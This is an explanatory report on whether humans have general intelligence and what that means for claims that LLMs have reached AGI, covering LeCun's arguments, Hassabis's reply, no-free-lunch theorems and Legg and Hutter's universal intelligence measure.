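# Do Humans Have General Intelligence? The Assumption, Its Denial, and the Human Standard for AI

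## What does it mean to assume that humans have general intelligence?

Researchers usually define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine's ability to do roughly what a human mind can do. Such definitions assume that humans have general intelligence, meaning cognitive ability that is both broad (covering many domains) and deep (strong within them). Some researchers and philosophers reject that assumption and hold that general intelligence does not exist in either machines or people.

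In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already have general intelligence. They write, "We assume, as we think Turing would have done, that humans have general intelligence." They add that some people think general intelligence does not exist at all, even in humans. They call this view coherent and philosophically interesting, but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. They cover both the premise and the opposing view in three sentences. This report calls the premise *the assumption* and the opposing view *the denial*.

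The philosopher Kenny Easwaran was one of the few early readers of the Comment who stopped at those sentences. Writing under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post at Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, he said he thought this was the important step, and he doubted the appeal to Alan Turing. Turing had a clear idea of universality in computation. A universal Turing machine can do whatever any other Turing machine does, once it has a coded description of that machine. But Easwaran saw no sign that Turing would have extended this idea to intelligence. Turing's 1950 paper asks whether machines can think, and by Easwaran's count the word "intelligence" occurs only once after the title. If he is right, citing Turing does little to support the assumption, and other reasons are needed.

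### General, universal and human-level

A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was also narrow, since it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it. A person plays chess worse than Deep Blue and does arithmetic worse than a calculator, but can also drive to the shop, follow an argument and learn a new game.

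Intelligence can be more or less general. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on AI risk, gives the example of AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go. A variant of its algorithm broke records in chess, and the same algorithm did well at Atari video games. It still could not fetch milk, but it was more general than the chess program Deep Blue. A system can also be general without being very capable. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes the first large language models as general although they were barely articulate.

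The definitions AI researchers cite most often on this question come from Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes them as defining *performance* as the depth of a system's capabilities, measured against human performance on a given task, and *generality* as the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target threshold. Their performance scale is based on percentiles of skilled adults. AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" on that scale, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), where "virtuoso" means the 99th percentile.

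Under these definitions, depth is already measured against human performance, and breadth depends on the level of performance chosen as the threshold. A person reaches the level of a competent adult on an enormous range of tasks, but that range no longer includes chess or arithmetic if the threshold is the level of the best machine. The claim that humans are general is therefore incomplete without a threshold, and some of the dispute is between people who assume different ones.

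*Universal intelligence* is a much stronger notion. Legg and Hutter informally describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their formal measure covers every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe. In each environment, the agent receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, and its success is its expected total reward. Its universal intelligence is the sum of its successes across all the environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Every agent gets some score on this measure. People also use "universal" more loosely, for a mind that could master any task, and hardly anyone thinks humans are universal in that sense. If Anyone Builds It concedes that they are not, since people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs do. Chen and colleagues concede this too. In an article for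 their university, UC San Diego, Erika Johnson gives the octopus's independent control of eight arms as an example of a capability that humans lack.

*Human-level intelligence* is a comparison with people. A program can reach the human level at chess and still be narrow. A program that reached the human level at everything people do would be as general as people are, however general that is. To get from "human-level" to "general", one needs the assumption that humans have general intelligence. This step is easy to miss in the Comment, whose title asks about human-level intelligence but whose conclusion concerns AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post written in reply, criticizes a similar slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that suggests superintelligence and film robots. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out another inconsistency. Chen and colleagues define general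 intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do, yet they call it anthropocentric bias when critics demand a body. Story objects that their definition was already anthropocentric.

### What the assumption is for

The assumption can do three different jobs in a theory, and writers often leave it unclear which one they want from it.

Assuming that humans have general intelligence can be a way to fix what the term means, just as "robins are birds" can be used to teach someone the word "bird". Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence has no bright-line test and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that people recognise paradigm cases without exact boundaries. Humans are a paradigm case, and a pocket calculator is a clear non-case.

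The assumption that humans have general intelligence can be used to prove that such intelligence is possible, since humans are an example of it. *If Anyone Builds It* uses the assumption this way. It notes that humans fly faster than a peregrine falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale in machines they designed, although their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Evolution could not have built knowledge of skyscrapers and moon rockets into human genes, so the book concludes that people must be able to learn about domains they were not born understanding.

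The assumption that humans have general intelligence can also supply the standard a machine has to meet. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI system should match. It criticizes earlier efforts for missing the full breadth of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

These uses of the assumption require very different things to be true. Fixing the meaning requires only that competent speakers treat people as clear cases of general intelligence. Setting a standard requires even less, because we can compare a machine with people whether or not people are general. The existence proof requires the most, because it needs both a criterion of generality that does not mention humans and evidence that humans meet it. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes such a criterion, namely how much a mind can learn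 rather than how much it knows, but admits that nobody has a mature formal theory behind it.

It is circular to use humans both to define general intelligence and to prove that it exists. If "general" just means "like us", then humans are general by definition, and their generality proves nothing about what minds can be. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accuse the whole field of defining generality in human terms and then holding humanity up as the paradigm. The objection holds against anyone who does both, but not against someone who only uses humans to define the term, or someone who cites achievements such as moon rockets as evidence that humans meet an independent criterion.

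A theorist can also use humans to work out what intelligence means without making them the standard for measuring it, and several do. Legg and Hutter collect informal definitions of *human* intelligence, extract what these have in common and build their measure from that. But they want an absolute measure, because an IQ score only ranks a person within a group, which would be no use for machines whose performance may differ by orders of magnitude and keeps changing as technology advances. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made AGI a cause in the 1990s, is blunter about the human standard. Musser quotes him as saying that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

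Goldfeder and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that humans are general in any meaningful sense, so they can't cite humans as the paradigm case of general intelligence or as proof that it can exist. Yet they still measure AI against humans, since the goal they propose in place of AGI is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill the gaps in what humans can do.

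In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature* answering the Comment, Vannacci (2026) grants that the concept of intelligence comes from the human case, but concludes from this that the test should not carry over to machines. He argues that when people behave intelligently, no rival explanation of the behaviour is available, whereas for an LLM there is one, the known mechanism of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Whether or not the argument succeeds, it shows that someone can accept the human origin of the concept and treat it as a reason against judging machines by human-style evidence.

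### The argument in steps

With the jobs apart, the reasoning of Chen and colleagues is easier to follow. Written out, it runs like this:

1. General intelligence is cognitive ability with breadth (mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning, creative work) and depth (strong performance in those domains, beyond superficial engagement).
2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like architecture, or superintelligence.
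3. People credit one another with it on the evidence of behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
4. Current LLMs supply such evidence, and supply more of it than people demand of one another.
5. So, insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs have it too.
6. Individual humans do have general intelligence. (This is the assumption.)
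7. So current LLMs have general intelligence, and AGI has arrived.

For step 4, the authors sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires achievements such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. They hold that frontier models have reached the first two. Johnson mentions a result at the lowest tier from another group at UC San Diego. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they took actual humans to be human.

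Accounts of the Comment switch without notice between the conditional claim in step 5 and the unconditional claim in step 7. Johnson's article opens with the claim that AGI "has already arrived". Further down, Chen states the conclusion conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Someone who denies that humans have general intelligence can accept Chen's whole sentence, because if nobody has it, LLMs can match people perfectly and still not have it. The sentence leaves open whether what humans and LLMs share is general intelligence, so the conclusion that AGI has arrived also requires step 6.

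The argument also relies on the assumption earlier, at step 2, though less visibly. Chen says general intelligence does not require perfection because no individual human knows everything or solves every problem. That is a good reason if we already count humans as generally intelligent, but a denier will say the same fact shows why we shouldn't. So the two sides can't simply agree on what general intelligence does not require and then discuss step 6. Step 5 can survive this, but only as a comparison between LLMs and people, with no prior agreement on what "general" means.

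Most published criticism of the Comment does not dispute the assumption that humans have general intelligence. Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, disputes step 3. He argues that a large enough look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without being intelligent at all, so an inference from behaviour has to take account of everything known about how the behaviour came about. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, dispute steps 3 and 4 together. They argue that success on benchmarks is weak evidence of flexible competence in new situations, which they say is what "AGI" originally meant, and that similar outputs can come from very different processes. These critics accept the idea of general intelligence and contrast LLMs unfavourably with people, so their objections would not support the denial even if they were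 all correct.

### Three forms of the denial

Those who do reject step 6 reject it for reasons that have little to do with each other.

The *denial of reach* holds that human abilities cover too small a part of all possible tasks to be called "general". Goldfeder and colleagues hold this view most clearly, arguing that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems and feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Supporting or refuting this view requires facts about what people can and cannot learn. It also requires a decision about which tasks belong in the comparison, because a long list of tasks that humans fail will not persuade someone who thinks those tasks are irrelevant.

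The *denial of unity* holds that people have many separate abilities and no single capacity. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different kinds of problems require different cognitive abilities and no one type can do everything. The announcement of her Santa Fe Institute lecture, *Transmission versus truth*, adds a developmental argument that the exploration suited to childhood, the resource-gathering of adulthood, and the care and teaching of old age each require motives and computational capacities that conflict with those of the others. In a direct reply to the Comment, *Turing cycles* similarly calls human-level intelligence a complicated grab bag of abilities.

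The evidence on whether human intelligence is unified comes from psychology and biology: how test scores correlate, how minds develop, and which abilities survive brain damage. Musser mentions that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Assessing this evidence doesn't require a view about the space of all possible tasks. But a grab bag of separate tools may be very large, and a mind made of them could still qualify as general intelligence if that means only breadth plus depth, as in step 1. Gopnik's objection therefore defeats the assumption only if general intelligence must also be one thing.

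The *denial of a neutral measure* holds that any weighting of tasks used to measure how general a mind is would be arbitrary. *General intelligence test*, a forum post, comes close to this view. It calls truly general intelligence impossible, though it keeps the term in everyday use for an agent that does not perform stupidly in a novel environment. Its argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning or search method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. Any ranking of minds by generality must therefore count some problems more than others. Legg and Hutter faced the same difficulty in constructing a measure. They note that no uniform weighting is possible over infinitely many environments, so some must count for more, and they give more weight to simpler ones. Someone who denies that there is a neutral measure has to show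 that this choice, and every other one, is arbitrary. Facts about human brains cannot settle that, because the dispute is over how to count those facts.

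## Are human brains too limited to count as general?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has argued since at least 2019 that human intelligence is not general. In an interview that year, released as the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he objected to the term AGI because it implies otherwise, and called human intelligence "very, very specialized." In December 2025 he went further on another podcast, The Information Bottleneck, saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence." The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported the remark along with a public reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun made his case more fully in February 2026, in the paper he wrote with Goldfeder and two others.

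### Chess, echolocation and blind spots

LeCun repeatedly uses chess as an example. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says that if people had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess. On the December podcast, he explained that strong play depends on searching a tree of possible moves and replies, and that human brains are too slow and have too little memory to search it widely. He also points out that computers are now better than people at calculating logarithm tables, which people once made careers of, and at solving integrals, which science-fiction writers imagined as a test of a robot's intelligence.

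Goldfeder and colleagues use similar examples to argue against two reasons for calling humans general. The first is how much an ordinary educated adult can already do, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. They reply that this adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is how much a person could learn, since anyone can take up medicine, plumbing or chess. They reply that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet it is not very hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. They add that many animals have abilities, such as echolocation, that humans lack at any high level.

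These examples show that people fall well short of what is possible at particular tasks. It's less clear that they show a lack of generality, since the $30 gadget that wins at chess can do nothing else. Carlsen is also an awkward example for the paper's own theory that humans adapt superbly to tasks that mattered in evolution and poorly to the rest. Chess did not matter in evolution, yet he plays enormously better than a beginner. Some blind people even learn to echolocate, detecting obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening for the echo, though none of them comes close to a bat. In both cases people can learn the skill, but only up to a limit that other systems exceed.

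LeCun also claims, more radically, that there are tasks people cannot even conceive of. He said in 2019 that humans seem general to themselves because they are general over everything they can imagine. He gives the example of a container of gas, which a few numbers, such as pressure, volume and temperature, describe well enough for most purposes. A complete description would give the position and momentum of every molecule. Physicists call the missing information entropy, and they call the energy associated with it heat. LeCun thinks the molecules may well move in highly structured ways that people are not wired to perceive.

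This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of being general, because a mind with enormous blind spots would have the same feeling, but it doesn't show how large our blind spots are. People have found out a great deal about things they cannot perceive, including ultraviolet light and gas molecules, whose motion physicists used to explain pressure long before anyone could observe a single molecule. LeCun uses the same example to make a different point in *Learning Abstractions*, where he places the ability to keep information that helps prediction, and drop the rest, at the root of intelligence. On that view, ignoring the individual molecules is mostly a sign of a mind working well. It would be a defect only if the molecules had some structure that another mind could use.

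### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun's optic nerve thought experiment is more precise because it describes a specific, structured task that he thinks a human brain could not learn.

The nerve from one eye contains about a million fibres. If each fibre is either active or inactive, the visual cortex receives a million bits at a time. Normally, signals from nearby points in the scene arrive close together in the cortex, where neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. This suits vision because edges and corners are local patterns. Suppose a surgeon cut the nerve and inserted a device that sent each fibre's signal to a random but fixed new destination. All the information would still arrive, but signals from neighbouring points would end up far apart in the cortex, at neurons with no connection between them. LeCun says there is "no way in hell" that the person would learn to see as well as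 before, even if the operation took place in infancy. The brain's wiring has the locality of the physical world built into it, which he calls specialisation.

Nobody has carried out this experiment. In the closest animal work, researchers rerouted the optic nerve without scrambling it. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how researchers operated on newborn hamsters and ferrets, damaging one of the usual targets of the retina's fibres and cutting the pathway that normally carries sound signals to the auditory thalamus, a relay station for hearing. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

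Makin and Krakauer (2023) review the ferret results in *Against cortical reorganisation*. When the animals grew up, their auditory cortex responded to light. Like a normal visual cortex, it had patches of cells that preferred edges at particular orientations, and its internal connections had come to resemble those of visual cortex. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur published a behavioural test in which they trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, then destroyed the normal visual pathway on the rewired side. The ferrets still responded to lights as lights rather than as sounds. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets' detection of light on that side collapsed, but their detection of sound did not.

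Makin and Krakauer dispute the common view that these results show any piece of cortex can learn any job. They accept that a new input reached the auditory cortex and that an orientation map formed there, but detecting a light does not require such a map. They think the auditory cortex applied signal detection, a generic operation it already had, to an unfamiliar input. The original paper also reported that the ferrets could tell finer stripes from coarser ones through the rewired pathway, which takes more than detection, though their vision was less sharp than normal. The ferret researchers suggested that the main sensory areas all perform similar, stereotyped operations whatever the input. If so, the cortex is versatile because these operations work for several senses, but it is limited to inputs they can handle.

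Sensory substitution gives comparable evidence in humans. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues seated blind volunteers in a chair with 400 small vibrating points in its back, which reproduced a camera's image on their skin. With practice the volunteers recognised common objects. Other devices turn images into sound, using pitch for height and loudness for brightness.

These experiments don't test LeCun's claim. They show that a brain can cope when spatially ordered information arrives by an unusual route, but LeCun's device would destroy that order while keeping the usual route. In the chair, neighbouring parts of the picture fell on neighbouring patches of skin. In the ferrets, the orientation map suggests that much of the spatial order survived the rerouting, because a cell can respond best to edges at a particular angle only if its inputs come from neighbouring points in the scene.

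Even if he is right about what would happen, the scrambled signal is still learnable. Points that are close together in the scene still tend to light up together, so a learner that could compare any fibre with any other could work out which ones belong side by side. An artificial network in which every input connects to every unit of the first layer learns scrambled images as well as ordinary ones, because the order of its inputs doesn't affect its learning. The thought experiment therefore describes a real limitation of the visual cortex that some other systems do not share. But a scientist who couldn't see through the scrambled nerve could still take a recording from it, use a computer to find the correlations, and restore the picture. Whether the experiment shows a limit on human intelligence depends on whether that term means what a piece of brain tissue can learn or what a person can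 work out.

### Counting what a brain cannot compute

LeCun calls his other argument a "quasi-mathematical demonstration." He considers training the visual system to detect a certain pattern. The task amounts to a Boolean function, a rule that assigns yes or no to every possible input. With three input bits, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. Each of the 8 can be assigned yes or no, so there are 2^8 = 256 different functions. In general, *n* bits give 2^*n* inputs and 2^(2^*n*) functions.

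| Input bits | Possible inputs | Possible yes/no functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1,024, or about 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

The transcript of the 2019 interview has "two to the one million" for both the number of inputs and the number of functions. That figure, which has 301,030 digits, is correct for the inputs, but the number of functions is 2 raised to that figure.

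In a post on X in December 2025, LeCun compared this with a brain's capacity. He assumed about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. At 32 bits per synapse, 3.2 × 10^15 bits would describe the whole brain. That allows at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different brains, which can compute at most that many functions. This exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent in the total number of functions has 301,030. Brains can therefore compute almost none of the possible functions, and LeCun concludes that humans are "ridiculously specialized."

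The arithmetic is correct, but the same limit applies to any physical system. Storing an arbitrary yes/no function requires a complete table of answers, with one bit for each possible input. On LeCun's figures, a brain has room for any such table only up to 51 input bits. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe stored one bit, the limit would rise to 265 input bits, still far below a million. Artificial networks face the same problem at a much smaller scale. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that small, fully connected networks trained on randomly chosen yes/no functions learned essentially all functions of up to four bits, but performance fell quickly after that. Adding neurons helped, but the table doubles in size with each additional input bit.

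The share of all possible functions that a brain can compute is a poor guide to whether humans are general, because it is practically the same for humans and worms. The nematode *C. elegans* has around 7,000 synapses, which on LeCun's reckoning allow at most 2^224,000 functions. A human brain can compute vastly more, but both shares are so close to zero that the difference between them is negligible.

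Practically all the functions in LeCun's total are random lists of yeses and noes, which can be mastered only by memorising them. A function has a pattern if some description of it is much shorter than its table of answers. "Say yes when most of the bits are on", for example, is a short description of an enormous table. But there are far fewer short descriptions than long ones, so very few functions can have one. Fewer than one function in a thousand has a description even ten or eleven bits shorter than its table, and that saving is negligible for a table with 2^1,000,000 entries.

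No learner could work out such a function from examples either. Suppose someone picks one of the 256 yes-or-no functions of three bits at random and reveals the answers for seven of the eight inputs. Two functions still fit, one giving yes for the last input and the other no, so nobody can do better than guess at random. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general version and give a larger example, in which a function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would say that 0 gives 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit the evidence, and they divide equally among all 19 possible answers. The preference for 0 comes from the learner's existing inclination towards simple rules.

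The counting argument also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each have one such function wired into them and survive a day only if they give the right answer. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all possible functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection improves later performance only if the starting population already favours some functions over others. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that real populations do, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones. Every successful learner is therefore specialised in the counting argument's sense, because it must favour some functions to learn at all. LeCun agrees that this limit is not unique to humans, saying in *Learning Abstractions* that "there can never be a completely general intelligence."

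The counting argument therefore proves that nothing is universal, which hardly anyone denied. To show that humans in particular are specialised, LeCun needs tasks with a pattern that some physical system can learn but people cannot. Chess at the level of the best programs is one such task, and the scrambled nerve may be another. A better example is predicting the shapes of proteins, which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does far more accurately than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues mention AlphaFold to make a different point, about the value of specialised AI. Proteins follow regularities, their shapes matter a great deal to medicine, and no one can predict them that well by unaided thought. A few examples like these support the denial of reach better than the count of 2^(2^1,000,000) functions does.

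### Turing machines and unlimited paper

Hassabis replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning. But he said that generality is about what an architecture could do in theory, and that a general one can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines.

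A Turing machine follows a fixed set of rules and has an unlimited tape to write on. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow any such rules too, and so can carry out any computation that a computer can. LeCun accepts this but replied, also on X, that this argument ignores efficiency, because a person working on paper is hopelessly slow at the great majority of problems and a chess player has limited time. In 1952, when no computer could yet run the chess program he had written, Turing played a game by working out the program's moves on paper, which took about half an hour a move. A modern chess program may go through billions of steps before it moves. At one step a second, a person would need more than 30 years to do a billion.

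Goldfeder and colleagues make the same reply in print. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program. Even if brains are, they say, people have finite memory, time and attention. LeCun illustrates what happens when researchers forget such limits with the General Problem Solver, a program Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. In principle it could solve any problem that could be posed as a search for a solution, but in practice the searches grew too fast. For example, there are about 60 million billion possible round trips through 20 cities, and finding the shortest gets harder as each additional city multiplies that number.

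Demanding efficiency is fair, because an ability that would take longer than the age of the universe to exercise is useless. But many of these searches are infeasible for computers too, so failing at them doesn't show that humans are unusually narrow. The objection counts against human generality only where another system is efficient and people are not, as in chess.

A further problem with Hassabis's claim is that being able to follow any program does not mean being able to learn everything. For any learner that a computer could run, there is a sequence of zeros and ones in which the learner guesses every next digit wrong. A computer can produce this sequence by running the learner to find each guess and then writing down the other digit. So no computable learner can learn everything computable, however much time, memory and data it has. Ebtekar and colleagues study an ideal method, Solomonoff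 induction, that competes with every computable learner, but no computer can run it. If brains are approximate Turing machines, as Hassabis says, they have this limitation too. His definition of "general" therefore requires something almost as unattainable as the universality he wanted to set aside.

Hassabis's argument from human achievements is stronger. LeCun had pointed out how badly humans play chess, and Hassabis thought it more remarkable that they invented it, along with the rest of modern civilisation "from science to 747s", using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Chess is the weaker example. People invented it for their own amusement, so it was bound to suit human minds, and we can't learn from it what lies outside their reach. The 747 is better evidence because people didn't choose the laws of aerodynamics and had to work within them to make it fly. But many thousands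 of people designed it together, using written records, mathematics and computers, so the example counts as evidence of human intelligence only if those aids count as part of it.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks human brains should count as general. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone could explain. He starts from Turing's idea of universality, which implies that universal computers differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks the same is true of people and any more advanced mind. Such a mind might think faster or remember more, but it could not have explanations that humans could never understand. People can also add speed and memory by building machines.

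LeCun's counting argument does not affect this claim, because a random table of answers has no explanation for people to miss. The scrambled nerve does not refute Deutsch either, because a scientist could work out what the device had done. The weak point in his argument is the step from computing to understanding. Someone who follows a chess program on paper can produce every move correctly without knowing that the symbols have anything to do with chess. In the same way, a person might carry out every step of a vastly superior mind's reasoning and never grasp what it was about. Deutsch needs to show that every explanation breaks down into parts that a human can understand and put back together within a lifetime, and the universality of computers does not show that. His claim is also hard to refute, because people may later explain whatever they cannot explain now.

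Whether humans can predict protein shapes depends on whether tools count. Unaided, they can't, but in 2020 they did it with AlphaFold, a machine built for the purpose. If AlphaFold counts as human ability, so does the $30 chess gadget. LeCun leaves tools out, while Hassabis and Deutsch rely on them. Even if they agreed about tools, they would still have to decide how many tasks chess, protein folding and aircraft design amount to, and how much weight to give each.

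## Is there a neutral way to measure how general a mind is?

If we count every possible problem equally, all minds tie, and a person does no better than someone tossing a coin. So we can't use this weighting to compare how general minds are, though it might seem the fairest because it gives no extra credit to anyone's favourite problems.

### Counting every problem equally

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied search problems in which each of a finite number of options has a value, and an algorithm tries options one at a time, using the values it has seen to choose the next. They proved that any two algorithms do equally well after trying the same number of different options, averaged over every possible way of assigning values to options. Hill climbing, which keeps moving to the neighbouring option with the highest value, is therefore no better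 on average at finding a maximum than random search or hill descending, which moves to the neighbour with the lowest value. Whatever an algorithm gains on some problems, it loses on the rest, which is why the theorems are called "no free lunch".

*No Free Lunch*, Strauss and Balasubramanian's commentary on the paper, traces the theorems about search, optimisation and generalisation to the same basic insight. Generalisation means predicting new cases from old ones. Suppose three items are each labelled yes or no, and a learner sees the first two labels and has to predict the third. The table shows how three rules perform on all eight possible labellings. "Repeat" predicts the same label as the second item's, "switch" predicts the opposite, and "always yes" predicts yes regardless of the first two labels.

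| Labels | Repeat | Switch | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong | right |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right | wrong |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right | right |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong | right |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right | wrong |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right | right |
| no, no, no | right | wrong | wrong |
| **Correct** | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** |

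If a yes/no function is chosen at random, with every function equally likely, the evidence a learner has seen always fits as many functions where the next answer is yes as functions where it is no. Every learner's average accuracy on unseen cases is therefore exactly one half, however clever its rule.

The tie disappears when some labellings are more likely than others. If "all yes" and "all no" each come up 35% of the time and the other six labellings 5% each, "repeat" is right 80% of the time, "always yes" 50% and "switch" 20%. More generally, Wolpert and Macready write that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it faces.

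François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, wrote a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one still. He wrote that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence, and that we know this for a fact from the no-free-lunch theorem. He argued that humans are specialised in being human, just as an octopus is specialised in being an octopus.

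Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It* and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He mainly argued that our world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. Someone who thought every sequence of coin tosses equally likely would still give even odds on the next toss after seeing a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule of succession does better. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) on the next toss, which is 1,001/1,002 after a thousand heads and no tails.

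Yudkowsky then ranked several ways of predicting coin tosses from less to more general. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule does about as well on that coin after a couple of hundred tosses, and it can also learn any other bias. A person can notice that heads-tails-tails keeps repeating, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. He put Solomonoff induction at the top. This ideal but uncomputable method would learn any pattern that a sufficiently short program could generate. If the tosses were pure noise, none of these methods would do very much worse than giving even odds every time.

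This defeats the theorem as an argument against general intelligence, because nobody needs to be good at predicting worlds without patterns. It also shows how one predictor can be more general than another without anyone agreeing on exact weights for different kinds of coin, since each predictor does only slightly worse than the one ranked below it on the simpler coins and much better on the others. But a person and an octopus don't compare this way. Yudkowsky says that humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, which is why people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. Walking on the Moon is good evidence of adaptability, but an octopus would still be better at controlling eight arms, and someone has to decide how much that counts.

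In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues gave evidence that real data are far from a uniform draw. They argued that datasets from many fields have much more structure than random labels would, and that neural networks tend towards simple solutions. Networks designed for images could compress the labels in unrelated tables of data, and language models were biased towards simple sequences even before training. These results help explain why one learning method can work in so many fields. They are weaker evidence about the universe as a whole, because people collected the data and chose most of the labels, and they tend to collect data where they hope to find a pattern.

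### Giving simpler worlds more weight

If simple patterns are more common in the world, a measure of generality could give them more weight. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does this. They defend it with Occam's razor, the principle that among hypotheses that fit the evidence, the simplest is preferable. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that people already regard using Occam's razor as intelligent.

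They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the computable environments μ that keep total reward at or below 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, while a long random string almost always has high complexity. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits more than another counts for 1/1,024 as much.

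Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, and agents get different scores. Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. Legg and Hutter put it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

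Nobody knows how humans would score. No program can compute *K* for every environment, so the formula can't be used directly as a test. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments but find it hard to say how people would do in more complex ones. They point out that much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and wonder whether a person's score might be "not that high" compared with some machine-learning algorithms.

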